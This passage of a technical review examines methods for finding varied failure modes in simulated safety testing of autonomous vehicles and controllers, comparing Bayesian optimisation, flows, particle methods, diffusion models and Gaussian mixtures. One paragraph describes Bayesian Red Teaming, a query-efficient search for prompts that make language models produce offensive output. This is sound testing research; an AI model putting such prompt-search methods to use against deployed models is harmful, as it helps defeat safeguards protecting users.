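One of the stopping rules ended the search once it had found a failure in every cluster that the grid had revealed. This also limits how far the results apply to real testing, because a tester who had already simulated the grid would not need the search. Without the grid's list of clusters, a tester who has found one cluster can't tell from the search whether another exists.

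### Looking for the edge of failure instead of its peak

Every failure region has a boundary, whether its failures score 0.95 or 0.90. A search for boundaries between safe and unsafe outcomes can therefore find regions that a search for the maximum score would abandon. Mullins and colleagues used this approach to test autonomous vehicles in 2018. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues combine it with two other rules for choosing tests in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023).

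Their method needs to know only whether each test passed or failed. It transforms the predictions of a Gaussian process into a probability of failure, f(x), which is 0.5 where nothing is known. The boundary rule chooses the scenario with the highest value of

[f(x)(1 − f(x)) + λσ(x)] × p(x)^(1/αt)

where p(x) is how likely the scenario is in ordinary operation, t is the number of rounds so far and α is a constant. The product f(1 − f) is largest at f = 0.5, where failure and success are equally likely. The exponent shrinks over time, so the search starts with boundaries in common situations and gradually gives rare ones equal weight.

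If the means in the earlier example were probabilities of failure, this rule would choose b. With Moss and colleagues' weight of λ = 0.1, and leaving out p(x), a scores 0.05 and b scores 0.28. A scenario on a known boundary, with f = 0.50 and a deviation of 0.02, would score 0.25. With p(x) included, it could score higher than b if b were much less likely in operation. A long boundary has many such scenarios, so in practice the search can spend its whole budget tracing the edge of one region.

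Moss and colleagues therefore alternate the boundary rule with an exploration rule, which picks uncertain scenarios, and a failure rule, which samples from the predicted failure regions. They tested each rule separately on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, one less likely to occur in operation than the other. The table gives averages over five runs of 90 tests.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in estimated failure probability | Scenario space correctly labelled safe or unsafe |
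|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% | 98% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% | 96% |
| Failure regions only | 71% | 22% | 96% |
| All three | 30% | 4% | 98% |

Failures occupy about 5% of the space in this problem, so a map that marks no failures would be about 95% correct. The boundary rule and the failure rule found many failures, but their maps were barely more accurate than that. Moss and colleagues conclude that the boundary rule needs exploration to avoid getting stuck on one failure mode.

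The combined method estimated the failure probability slightly more accurately than exploration alone, but five runs are too few to establish such a small difference. The clearer benefit of combining the rules is that the tester gets far more examples of failure without losing accuracy.

On a problem with three separate failure regions, the combined method labelled 99.8% of the space correctly with 999 tests, compared with 98.6% to 99.0% for random or evenly spaced tests. Of the combined method's tests, 46% failed, while about 5% of the random or evenly spaced tests did.

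Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, designed for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 led to failures, which fell in several separate regions. Sampling from ordinary operation would have produced about six failures. All of these problems have only two parameters, which makes it much easier to map every boundary.

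### Penalising repetition

Testers can also keep searching for high scores but subtract a penalty for similarity to failures already found. With λ = 1, the upper confidence bound was 0.97 for a and 0.80 for b. Suppose a has a similarity of 0.9 to a known failure, b has a similarity of 0, and the tester subtracts half the similarity from each bound. The ratings are then 0.52 for a and 0.80 for b, so the search picks b instead of a.

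*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes Bayesian Red Teaming, which uses such a penalty when searching for prompts that make language models and image generators produce offensive or unsafe output. The Gaussian process predicts only how offensive the output will be. The algorithm calculates the penalty directly from how many words and phrases a prompt shares with earlier successful ones, then combines the prediction and the penalty in an expected improvement. It adjusts the penalty's weight during the search according to how varied the successful prompts are.

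Lee and colleagues also change what counts as an improvement. When determining the best result so far, the algorithm treats every past success as if it had only just crossed the threshold for offensive output. A new prompt therefore doesn't have to produce more offensive output than earlier ones to be worth trying. In the driving example, this would remove the reason for abandoning region B, because a failure that scores 0.90 would count as much as one that scores 0.95.

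A version that also edits prompts found more than three times as many successful prompts as earlier methods, using 20,000 queries to a chatbot on one large pool of prompts. The successful prompts were also more varied, but the measure of variety is again overlap in wording, so two prompts that share no words count as different even if they exploit the same weakness.

Repetition is a particular risk when testers run many simulations in parallel. If they take the ten highest-rated scenarios, all ten may be close to one another. Lee and colleagues choose each batch with a determinantal point process, which is more likely to select a set of tests the less they resemble each other. For two equally promising tests with similarity s, the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to the determinant of their similarity matrix, 1 − s². A pair with a similarity of 0.1 is therefore about five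 times as likely to be chosen as a pair with a similarity of 0.9.

### A language model that proposes the tests

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a language model to choose the tests. The language model builds each test by picking one keyword from each category in a list, such as "snow" for the weather and "tall mountains" for the background. A separate Gaussian process for each category models which keywords lead to failures. On a fixed fraction of steps, the Gaussian processes pick the test instead.

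Martin and colleagues tried this on networks that recognise coloured digits, with 100 combinations of digit and colour. They created faults by leaving all sevens, all cyan digits or ten random combinations out of the training data. The language model found the failures faster when they had a pattern, because after a few sevens failed it could predict that the other sevens would too. It did worse on the random combinations.

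The design of the surrogate may have contributed to this. With ten faulty combinations scattered over ten digits and ten colours, each digit and each colour fails one time in ten on average. A model that treats digits and colours separately will therefore estimate almost the same failure rate for every digit and every colour, and it cannot represent a fault specific to one combination, such as a red three.

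In a second experiment, Martin and colleagues tested a system that detects other aircraft from a camera, using 1,440 combinations of weather, season, time of day, cloud and background. The search found many more failures with the override than without it. The reason is unclear because the paper describes the override in two incompatible ways. In the algorithm, it picks the test with the highest predicted risk, weighted by how likely that test is in operation, but in the discussion of the results it picks the most uncertain test. The first version would favour known kinds of failure and the second would favour new ones. Martin and colleagues warn that the search can miss failures unrelated to those it has already found.

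### What a Gaussian process can overlook

As parameters are added, each simulation gives information about a rapidly shrinking share of the scenario space. With a length scale of 0.2, a result has a correlation above one half with results for scenarios up to about 0.24 away. This neighbourhood covers up to 17% of the space with two parameters, but less than 0.1% with six. Running many more simulations makes the surrogate slow to fit, because the fitting time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results. Lee and colleagues avoid this by fitting the surrogate to a well-spread subset of the results.

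Extra parameters are less of a problem if some of them hardly matter. Fitting a kernel with a separate length scale for each parameter can identify these, which in effect leaves a smaller space to search. Awasthi and colleagues describe their method as scalable because it needed a similar number of simulations with six parameters as with three. But one of the added parameters, the car's sideways position, had little effect. Failures also made up 35% of the scenarios in the larger grid, compared with 8% in the smaller one, so the experiment is a weak test of how well the method scales.

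Abrupt changes in outcome are harder to handle because a smooth kernel assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. Suppose two simulations 0.1 apart were both harmless, and the length scale is again 0.2. Halfway between them, the predicted standard deviation is only 0.04, compared with 1 before any simulation. The search is therefore very unlikely to sample there, even if a narrow strip of failures lies between the two, such as a half-second window in which a cyclist is hidden behind a van. Moss and colleagues use a rougher kernel that allows more variation between neighbours, but this also makes each simulation less informative about nearby scenarios.

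In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) handle abrupt changes by first sorting scenarios into classes. They start with scenarios that are dangerous for a generic car model, and use a Gaussian process to learn where the tested car behaves differently from the model. For each scenario, they estimate the probability that there is any difference, fit a separate Gaussian process to each class, and average the two predictions, weighted by probability. For example, if there is a 30% chance of a difference of 0.8, and otherwise no difference, the estimate is 0.24.

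This stops results from the many scenarios that show no difference from flattening the predictions for the rest. In a study of vehicles cutting in, Feng and colleagues report that it made testing 10 to 100 times more efficient. But they aim to estimate the accident rate precisely, not to find more failure modes, and sorting scenarios into classes cannot reveal a narrow strip of failures that no simulation has hit.

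Random variation in the simulator makes a single result less reliable, and the term σ_n² in the formulas accounts for this. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a single score of 0.9 gives that scenario a predicted mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Without the noise term, the surrogate would predict exactly 0.9 with no uncertainty. But if r⁺ is the highest score observed, one score inflated by noise can make real failures elsewhere look like no improvement.

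Moss and colleagues' method avoids this because it doesn't compare scenarios with a record. In a small navigation problem with random outcomes, about 9% of its tests failed, compared with 0.041% under ordinary operation. But when outcomes are random, failure regions don't have sharp edges, so a tester has to decide how often a scenario must fail before it counts as part of one.

### Using cheaper simulators

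If a detailed simulator allows too few runs to explore the space, testers can do part of the search in a faster and less accurate one. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, introduced this approach on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They link the two simulators by assuming that

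r_accurate(x) = η r_rough(x) + gap(x)

where η is a constant and the gap is a second Gaussian process, which learns where the simulators disagree. The search then chooses a scenario and a simulator together. It picks the pair whose result should reveal the most about the location of the worst scenario per unit of cost.

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) ran a larger study, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, which added highway driving, merging and roundabouts and tried both two and three simulators. They counted a failure found in a rougher simulator as real only if it also occurred in the accurate one. Each real failure took 3% to 70% less simulation effort to find than with Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator alone, depending on the task and the number of simulators.

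In four of the five tasks, though, the search that used only the accurate simulator found more real failures in the same number of runs. The study also tested TuRBO, a version of Bayesian optimisation for problems with many parameters. TuRBO searches inside a box around the best result so far, which it enlarges after successes and shrinks after setbacks. It found the most failures in three tasks, including the two with nine parameters, but many of these failures may be alike because it stays close to its best result. The study doesn't report how many failure modes any of the methods found.

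Simulations that need less compute could allow more exploration, but only of failures that the rough simulator can reproduce. In the highway task with two simulators, the rough one had fewer cars on the road, and 89% of the 200 runs used it. That left about 21 runs in the accurate simulator to explore a space with nine parameters. If the tested car fails only in denser traffic, the scenario will look safe in the rough simulator, and the search will probably never try it in the accurate one.

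## How can a generator be pushed away from failures it already covers?

Bayesian optimisation picks tests one at a time. Other methods train a generator, a probability distribution from which testers can draw any number of scenarios. If training only rewards a high average risk score, the optimal distribution puts all its probability on the riskiest scenario, which is mode collapse. To find several failure modes, testers instead define a target distribution p* that gives some probability to every scenario worth testing, and train the generator's distribution p to match it.

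*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) takes the nominal distribution, which describes ordinary operation, and keeps only the scenarios in which the system fails. Each failure mode then appears as often as it would among real failures. With only two modes, if A is nine times as common as B in operation, one test in ten comes from B. Other target distributions make a scenario more probable the higher its risk score, so they also include near misses.

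### Two directions of one divergence

Training needs a measure of how far p is from p*. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. It has two versions, depending on which distribution supplies the scenarios for the average:

reverse: KL(p‖p*) = average of ln[p(x) / p*(x)] over scenarios drawn from the generator

forward: KL(p*‖p) = average of ln[p*(x) / p(x)] over scenarios drawn from the target

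Both are zero if the distributions match, but they penalise mismatches differently. Suppose the only parameter is the cyclist's starting position, and the target has two equal bell-shaped peaks at −3 and +3 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A generator that is a single Gaussian can copy the right-hand peak or cover both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16 metres.

| Generator | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
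|---|---|---|
| Narrow, on the right-hand peak | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| Wide, over both peaks | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Minimising the reverse divergence therefore concentrates the generator on one peak, while minimising the forward divergence spreads it over both. The wide generator wastes many tests, because a quarter of its scenarios start within a metre of the midpoint, where only 2% of the target lies. Avoiding this waste requires a generator that can have more than one peak.

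The reverse divergence gives a generator only a limited penalty for collapsing onto one mode, though *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, slightly exaggerates in stating that there is no penalty. With two equal peaks, the missed peak adds nothing to the average, but its probability moves to the other peak, where p becomes twice as high as p*. The penalty is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69. With ten equal peaks, collapsing onto one would give a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3. The forward divergence's penalty, by contrast, grows without limit as p approaches zero at a peak of the target.

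Even so, much of machine learning uses the reverse version because it is easier to estimate. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on language models that solve reasoning problems, points out that the forward version requires samples from the target, which for a tester are the failures the search has not found yet. The reverse version requires only scenarios from the generator.

This convenience also makes the collapse hard to detect. Testers can compute the risk of a scenario, but they usually know p* only up to a constant factor, because finding the factor would require adding up the risk over the whole scenario space. Nearly every scenario from the narrow generator has a p-to-p* ratio of 2. Without knowing the factor, testers can't distinguish this from a perfect match, which would also produce a constant ratio.

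Reweighting doesn't fully solve this. In *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule*, Wang, Chi and Dinner (2025) estimate the forward divergence by importance sampling from an earlier generator, with weights w = p*/p. The estimate can still miss regions where that generator has almost no probability, as in the example with two failure regions. They monitor training with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of samples when all weights are the same. But 1,000 scenarios from the narrow generator in that example would have an effective sample size close to 1,000, even though half the target is missing.

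One remedy, called annealing, is to start with a broad target and sharpen it gradually. While the target is broad, its peaks overlap and the generator can cover them all. Each sharpening lowers the effective sample size by about 5%, and training continues until it recovers. On a model of a biochemical oscillator, annealing took a tenth of the computing time of a standard sampling method. A tester could start from ordinary traffic and increase the weight on risk step by step.

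### What an entropy bonus adds

A simpler way to discourage concentration is to reward the generator for randomness. The objective becomes

J(p) = average risk + τH(p), where H(p) = −average of ln p(x)

Both averages run over scenarios from the generator. H is the entropy, which is higher the more evenly the generator spreads its probability, and τ sets the size of the bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that grade the reasoning of language models, proves a more general result, in which the penalty is the divergence from some reference distribution. If the reference is uniform, the best generator has

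p(x) ∝ exp(r(x)/τ)

It therefore gives every scenario some probability, and the paper concludes that the generator cannot collapse. In practice, that probability can be very small. Suppose regions A and B each fill 1% of the scenario space and have risk scores of 1.0 and 0.8, while the other 98% has a score of 0.

| Size of the bonus, τ | Tests in A | Tests in B | Harmless tests |
|---|---|---|---|
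| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | Almost none |
| 0.2 | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 95% |

A small bonus leaves B with few tests, and a large one brings the generator close to uniform sampling. No setting gives A and B equal shares, because the bonus rewards spreading in general, regardless of which scenarios form a separate failure mode. The result also describes only the best possible generator. Maximising J minimises the reverse divergence from exp(r/τ), so a generator that has already collapsed onto A may get no training signal that B exists.

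### A generator that lowers the value of what it has learned

The intersection experiment by Ding and colleagues, with its car, cyclist and four parameters, uses the generator's own density to send the search elsewhere. The generator is a normalising flow, which draws a random point z from a Gaussian and turns it into a scenario through a series of invertible functions. Because testers can run the functions backwards, they can compute the exact density of any scenario:

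p(x) = N(f(x)) × |det ∂f/∂x|

Here f maps the scenario back to its point z, N is the Gaussian density at z, and the determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space. A flow can turn a single Gaussian into a distribution with several peaks, so it could cover both patches of starting positions from which a collision is likely.

A second component, the sampler, chooses which scenarios to simulate for training. It looks for scenarios with a high value of

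c(x) = r(x) − γp(x)

where γ controls how strongly the generator's density counts against a scenario. With γ = 1, suppose region A has a risk of 1.0 and the generator has already given it a density of 0.5, while region B has a risk of 0.8 and a density near 0. Then c is 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B, so sampling moves to B although A is riskier. As the generator learns B, the value there falls too.

The right γ depends on the scale of the parameters, because a density is a probability per unit of volume. If all parameters run from 0 to 1, a generator that draws half its scenarios from a region covering 2% of the space has an average density of 25 there. With γ = 1, c in that region would be about −24, far below its value for a harmless scenario that the generator never draws. The sampler would then favor mainly unfamiliar scenarios, as novelty search does.

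The simulator supplies no gradient, so the sampler estimates one from random trials. It shifts a scenario slightly in M random directions ε, simulates each version and computes

∇c(x) ≈ (1/Mσ) Σ ε c(x + σε)

where σ is the size of the shifts. It then takes a small step in that direction. This finds the nearest high value, which need not be the highest. If c is 0.5 in A, 0.8 in B and 0 between them, a scenario that starts in A stays there. It leaves only if the generator's density grows until c in A falls below its surroundings. Otherwise, the sampler needs starting points on B's slopes.

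In an artificial problem with four peaks, Ding and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives. A sampler that followed the risk score alone got stuck at one peak. One that added the uncertainty of a Gaussian process to the risk could reach all four, but it also sampled many unimportant points and covered the peaks unevenly. The sampler that subtracted the generator's density covered all four.

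### What the weights make the generator learn

The generator trains on the sampler's scenarios by weighted likelihood. It adjusts p to raise the average of w(x) ln p(x), where

w(x) = r(x) + βq(x)

The density q comes from a second flow, trained on cyclists' movements recorded by drones at German intersections, and β sets the influence of q. With this term, the generator mostly stopped producing scenarios in which the cyclist rode in the opposite direction to the recorded cyclists.

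Because the two terms are added, a dangerous scenario that never occurs in traffic still has the weight r, and a common but harmless one still has the weight βq. Multiplying r by q, as in the target of Delecki and colleagues, would bring both weights close to zero. The sum therefore preserves dangerous events that are missing from the recordings.

To find out which distribution this training leads to, let s(x) be the density of the sampler's scenarios. The generator maximises

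∫ s(x) w(x) ln p(x) dx

while its total probability must remain 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one scenario to another brings no gain, so s(x)w(x)/p(x) must have the same value everywhere. Hence

p(x) = s(x) w(x) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total 1. The same p minimises the forward divergence from the distribution on the right-hand side.

Under this formula, the mix of scenarios depends heavily on the sampler. If A and B are equally large and the sampler visits them equally often, their weights of 1.0 and 0.8 mean that 56% of the generator's scenarios come from A and 44% from B. If the sampler visits A four times as often, A's share rises to 83%. If the sampler never visits B, training doesn't push the generator to produce scenarios there, even though the generator trains on the forward divergence.

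With a uniform sampler and β = 0, the generator's density p is proportional to the risk r, so ln p equals ln r plus a constant. This also conflicts with Ding and colleagues' claim that ln p will be roughly proportional to r. Raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to ln p as raising it from 0.5 to 1.0, but under their claim the second increase would add about five times as much as the first.

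In one of the paper's plots, log-density rises almost linearly with risk. The training objective alone does not produce that shape, but the sampler's preference for risky scenarios could contribute to it.

Sampling scenarios with a density proportional to risk also produces many near misses. With r = exp(−d), a scenario in which the cyclist passes one metre from the car has 37% of the density of a direct hit. Testers can concentrate on more dangerous scenarios by drawing z from a narrower Gaussian, as Ding and colleagues did when they tested six driving policies. This may reduce variety, because failure modes that correspond to points far from the centre of the Gaussian will appear less often or not at all.

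### A collision rate of 100% from one failure mode

Ding and colleagues compared versions of their generator with several other methods on ten routes. For each route, they drew 1,000 scenarios after training and measured the share that ended in a collision. They judged variety from plots and the mixture weights, and the last column of the table gives their description of it.

| Method | Simulator runs for training | Collision rate | Variety |
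|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 100,000,000 | 100% | Several modes |
| Hand-written rules | – | 35% | Fixed scenarios |
| Uniform sampling | None | 9% | Not reported |
| Single Gaussian | 1,000 | 97% | One mode |
| Gaussian mixture | 1,000 | 98% | One component dominates |
| Flow with uniform sampler | 100,000 | 100% | Not reported separately |
| Flow with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 100% | One mode |
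| Flow with adaptive sampler | 3,000 | 100% | Several modes |

The grid's 100% presumably refers to the dangerous scenarios that testers would keep after the search. It cannot be a share of all simulated scenarios, since only about 9% of uniformly drawn scenarios end in a collision.

One version replaces the adaptive sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to reach probable regions of the scenario space but has trouble crossing the improbable regions between them. With this sampler, the same flow produced only one mode. The mixture could have had several modes, but reinforcement learning on its own scenarios strengthened the component that was already ahead. Both results fit the calculation above, because even a flexible generator cannot learn about failures that never reach its training data.

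The Hamiltonian version missed a failure mode, which its collision rate cannot show. It looks best by collision rate and number of runs, since it reached 100% with a third of the adaptive sampler's runs. Ding and colleagues judged coverage from plots, and a person also decided when each distribution looked stable enough to stop counting runs, so the training run counts are rough. Counting how many of the 1,000 scenarios fell into each collision patch on each route would have shown whether the adaptive sampler covers the patches evenly or produces, for example, 990 scenarios in one and ten in the other.

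### Scenarios that repel each other

The density of a flow discourages repetition indirectly, through the next round of sampling. Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang proposed in 2016, does so directly. It keeps a set of N scenarios, called particles, and moves all of them at once:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + εφ(xᵢ)

φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ∇ln p*(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼk(xⱼ, xᵢ)]

Here ε is the step size, ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ, and the kernel k = exp(−D²/h) is close to 1 for nearby particles and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term pulls a particle towards more probable scenarios by averaging the slopes at its position and its neighbours'. The second term equals (2/h)(xᵢ − xⱼ)k, so it pushes particle i directly away from particle j.

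A single particle has no others to push it, so it climbs to the nearest peak. With h = 1, two particles 0.1 apart push each other with a strength of 0.20. The push is strongest, at 0.86, when they are about 0.7 apart, and falls to 0.07 at a distance of 2. Exact copies don't push each other and receive identical updates, so they never separate.

The particles spread out around a peak, and some may be pushed over a nearby ridge. But the push fades with distance, so it won't carry a particle across a wide harmless area. If no particle starts near B, the method can miss B, just as a sampler that follows slopes can.

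Repulsion also weakens as the number of parameters d grows. If the target is a standard Gaussian and the particles are already spread like it, two particles are typically about √(2d) apart. Testers usually set h to the square of the median distance, so one neighbour pushes with a strength of about 2/(e√(2d)), while the slope of the target's log-density, which pulls particles toward the peaks, grows like √d. The ratio of push to pull is therefore about 0.52/d, which is roughly one sixth with three parameters and less than 1% with 60. Keeping the same balance with 60 parameters as with three would take about 20 times as many particles. With fewer, the particles crowd together near the peaks.

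### Repulsion between road users

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, use the method in a tool called PToP, which chooses the starting positions for tests in CARLA. Each scene contains 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. PToP treats each road user as a particle with only three parameters, which are its distance ahead of the car, its sideways distance and its heading. This avoids the problem that arises with many parameters, but it means the repulsion separates road users within a scene rather than separating scenes from each other.

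PToP uses adaptive random testing to vary its scenes. It generates random scenes and picks the one furthest from its nearest neighbour among the scenes already simulated. A small neural network, the hazard model, then predicts how dangerous each road user's starting position is. PToP moves the road users with the most dangerous positions, five in these experiments, by Stein variational gradient descent. The target distribution is proportional to exp(τ × predicted hazard), and an extra rule keeps the road users at least a lane's width apart.

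Once the scene starts, a separate method controls the other road users. In the main experiments, this method is based on KING, which adjusts their steering and speed step by step to make a collision more likely. After each run, PToP trains the hazard model on how close each road user came to the car, how fast the gap was closing and how their headings compared. PToP needs this model because the simulator does not provide the gradients that the particle updates require.

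Liang and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 on four maps, with 400 runs per method and four repetitions. They counted collisions, crossed solid lines, red-light violations and unnecessary stops of more than 15 seconds. The abstract reports improvements of up to 27.68% in the rate of violations, 9.6% in diversity and 16.78% in map coverage.

All three are relative gains, and each comes from a different comparison. The first is a rise over GARL, a method that combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning, from 18.06% to 23.06% on the Town 1 map. The second is a rise over MOSAT and KING in the average distance between failing scenarios, from 0.302 to 0.331, also in Town 1. The third is a rise over GARL from 54.41% to 63.54% in Town 10. The "up to" figures for diversity and map coverage aren't the largest gains. Map coverage in Town 7, for example, rose 43%, from 55.70% with MOSAT to 79.65%.

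None of these measures counts failure modes. Distance and map coverage both depend on where road users start, so repeating the same rear-end collision on 50 streets would raise map coverage. The study's only measure of how varied road users' movements are is the share of the map's waypoints that they pass. This share was slightly lower for PToP than for KING on all four maps.

The paper's ablation tests also raise doubts about the repulsion itself. One version applies the particle updates to random scenes, without adaptive random testing. It can be compared with plain KING, which also starts from random scenes but doesn't move any agents beforehand.

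| Map | Violations, random scenes (KING) | Violations, random scenes with particle updates | Violations, full PToP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 21.0% | 20.2% | 23.1% |
| Town 4 | 15.2% | 15.1% | 18.3% |
| Town 7 | 26.1% | 27.2% | 30.1% |
| Town 10 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 19.8% |

The particle updates alone did not clearly increase the rate of violations and left the average distance between failing scenarios almost unchanged, although map coverage rose on three of the four maps. Adding adaptive random testing improved both violations and distance on all four maps. Liang and colleagues did not test it without the particle updates, so it may account for most of the gain.

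Attraction can also overwhelm repulsion. When Liang and colleagues raised τ from 1 to 5, the particles collapsed into one mode and road users ended up unrealistically close together. Using 20 particles instead of five in Town 4 made the failing scenarios less varied, lowering the average distance between them to 0.25, which is below every method in the main comparison.

### Learning the distribution with diffusion models

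Flows and particles both rely on slopes to reach new failures. Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model on simulation results instead. Their method, DiFS, generates a sequence of disturbances, such as errors in the system's sensor readings at each moment. The model takes the desired distance from failure as an input. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Simulate 10,000 sequences from ordinary operation and train the model on the results.
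2. Ask the model for sequences whose distance from failure lies between zero and the current threshold.
3. Simulate these sequences and lower the threshold to a chosen quantile of the new results, such as the median.
4. Train on all stored sequences below the threshold, and repeat until it reaches zero.

This resembles annealing because the target starts with easy cases and narrows towards failures. Keeping results from earlier rounds also makes a mode less likely to disappear by chance.

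One test adds errors to a simulated lunar lander's perceived position and orientation at each of 200 time steps, or 400 numbers in all. A landing outside the pad counts as a failure. The failures form two groups, which correspond to constant errors that make the lander drift. Failures are so rare that Delecki and colleagues needed two billion random simulations, which would take 520 days on one processor core, to collect about 1,000 of them for comparison.

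They use that collection to measure coverage directly. For each of the 1,000 reference failures, they find the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the collection. The reference failure counts as covered if the method being tested has produced a failure within that distance of it.

| Method, after 100,000 simulations | Tests that fail | Reference failures covered |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
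| DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Cross-entropy method with two Gaussians | 0% | – |

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. A tester who looked only at the first column would choose this method, although its failures resemble just 3% of those in the collection. The intersection experiment did not include this measurement.

In a follow-up study, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal when they trained a diffusion model to generate sensor errors for a car at a four-way intersection. When the other vehicle came from the north, 1.3% of tests from a single-Gaussian method produced failures, compared with 0.48% for the diffusion model. But the Gaussian's failures covered 48% of the reference failures, compared with 90% for the diffusion model's. For the other three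 directions, the diffusion model was better on both measures.

A generator can still score high on this coverage measure while missing rare failure modes, because common modes supply most of the reference failures. If a mode accounts for 1% of all failures, a generator can miss it and still reach 99% coverage. With about 1,000 reference failures, an even rarer mode may not appear in the collection at all. The method is also impractical for most real systems, since testers who could run two billion simulations would have less need for a generator.

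DiFS doesn't correct for which scenarios the model produced in earlier rounds. By the formula p = sw/Z, training on unweighted failures reproduces the sampler's balance between modes, so an accidental preference for one mode could persist. The high coverage on the lander suggests this did little harm there. However, Delecki and colleagues identified more than one group of failure-causing disturbances in only two of the study's four robotics problems, the lander and a pendulum that can fall left or right.

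Some generators learn from a collection of dangerous scenarios instead of searching for failures of a particular system. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, which learns how to move samples from one distribution to another in small steps. The model compresses each traffic scene into a short description, then shifts the descriptions of ordinary scenes towards those of dangerous ones. Testers can stop the shift halfway to get a milder scenario.

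The time to a collision fell below three seconds in 45.8% of the scenarios produced by Gong and colleagues' method, compared with 22.9% to 31.2% for three other methods. The researchers did not measure how many kinds of danger these scenarios contain. They collected about 500 real dangerous scenes, kept a fifth of them for evaluation, and trained on the rest and about 10,000 simulated ones. In every simulated scene, a vehicle either cut in or braked hard. A generator trained to match this collection is unlikely to produce a cyclist emerging from behind a van unless the real scenes include one.

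## When does a Gaussian mixture capture several failure modes?

A Gaussian mixture is one of the simplest generators that can produce several kinds of failure. It combines several bell curves. Testers want each curve to cover a different failure mode, but one can come to dominate the mixture, as happened in the 2020 intersection experiment. The outcome depends on how many curves there are, how testers fit them and which scenarios they fit them to.

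### Fitting several bell curves at once

A mixture with K components has the density

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, C_K)

where N is the density of a Gaussian, μ_k is the centre of component k, and the covariance matrix C_k sets its width and direction. The weights π_k add up to 1. To generate a scenario, a tester picks a component with a probability equal to its weight and draws from that Gaussian.

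If testers knew which component each failure belonged to, they could fit each Gaussian separately. Since they don't, they use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. For every scenario xᵢ, calculate the probability that it came from component k, which is γᵢₖ = π_k N(xᵢ; μ_k, C_k) / p(xᵢ).
2. Refit each component to all the scenarios, counting scenario i in proportion to γᵢₖ. The new weight is the average of γᵢₖ over the scenarios, and the new centre is Σᵢ γᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ γᵢₖ. The new covariance is a weighted average of the same kind.

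Suppose two equally weighted components have centres at −3 and +3 metres and standard deviations of 1 metre. A cyclist who starts at +0.5 metres then belongs to the right-hand component with 95% probability, so this position counts almost entirely towards that component's new centre.

The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but it can converge to a poor solution. If both components start in region A, they may divide A between them instead of covering both A and B.

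The number of components can also differ from the number of failure modes. Two equally weighted components with standard deviations of 1 metre form a single peak if their centres are no more than 2 metres apart. Conversely, Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams show in *On the Number of Modes of a Gaussian Mixture* that a mixture can have more peaks than components if the components differ in shape.

### The cross-entropy method

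Expectation-maximisation needs failures to fit, and testers usually start with none. The cross-entropy method finds them by repeating four steps:

1. Draw scenarios from the current mixture, for example 1,000.
2. Simulate them and rank them by risk score.
3. Keep the riskiest, for example the top 10%.
4. Refit the mixture to the scenarios kept.

The first mixture is broad. Each refit shifts it towards more dangerous scenarios, so the ones selected become riskier until most of them are failures.

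Like a normalising flow, a Gaussian mixture trained by minimising the forward divergence can still miss a failure mode that is rare in its training data, which here consists of the scenarios kept in step 3.

Suppose a mixture starts with one component on region A and one on region B, with equal weights. In every round, a scenario from A is twice as likely to make the cut as one from B. (The numbers are invented.)

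| Round | B's weight before the round | Expected number from B among the 100 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33 |
| 2 | 33% | 20 |
| 3 | 20% | 11 |
| 4 | 11% | 6 |
| 5 | 6% | 3 |
| 6 | 3% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.5% | 0.8 |

In the seventh round, there is a 46% chance that no scenario from B is selected. If that happens, B's weight drops to zero, and the mixture never draws from B again.

The component may stop working even earlier, because estimating a full covariance matrix for four parameters takes at least five scenarios. From the fifth round, B is likely to have fewer, so its Gaussian covers only a lower-dimensional slice of the scenario space.

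This takeover follows the same arithmetic as selection in a genetic algorithm. It does not occur in this form when the aim is to estimate a failure probability, because importance sampling weights each kept scenario to correct for the mixture's oversampling of A. If A and B are equally common in operation but B's mixture weight is only 5%, a failure from B counts 19 times as much as one from A. On average, the refit therefore restores B's mixture weight to 50%. But it can restore B only if at least one scenario from B is kept.

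### Keeping small components alive

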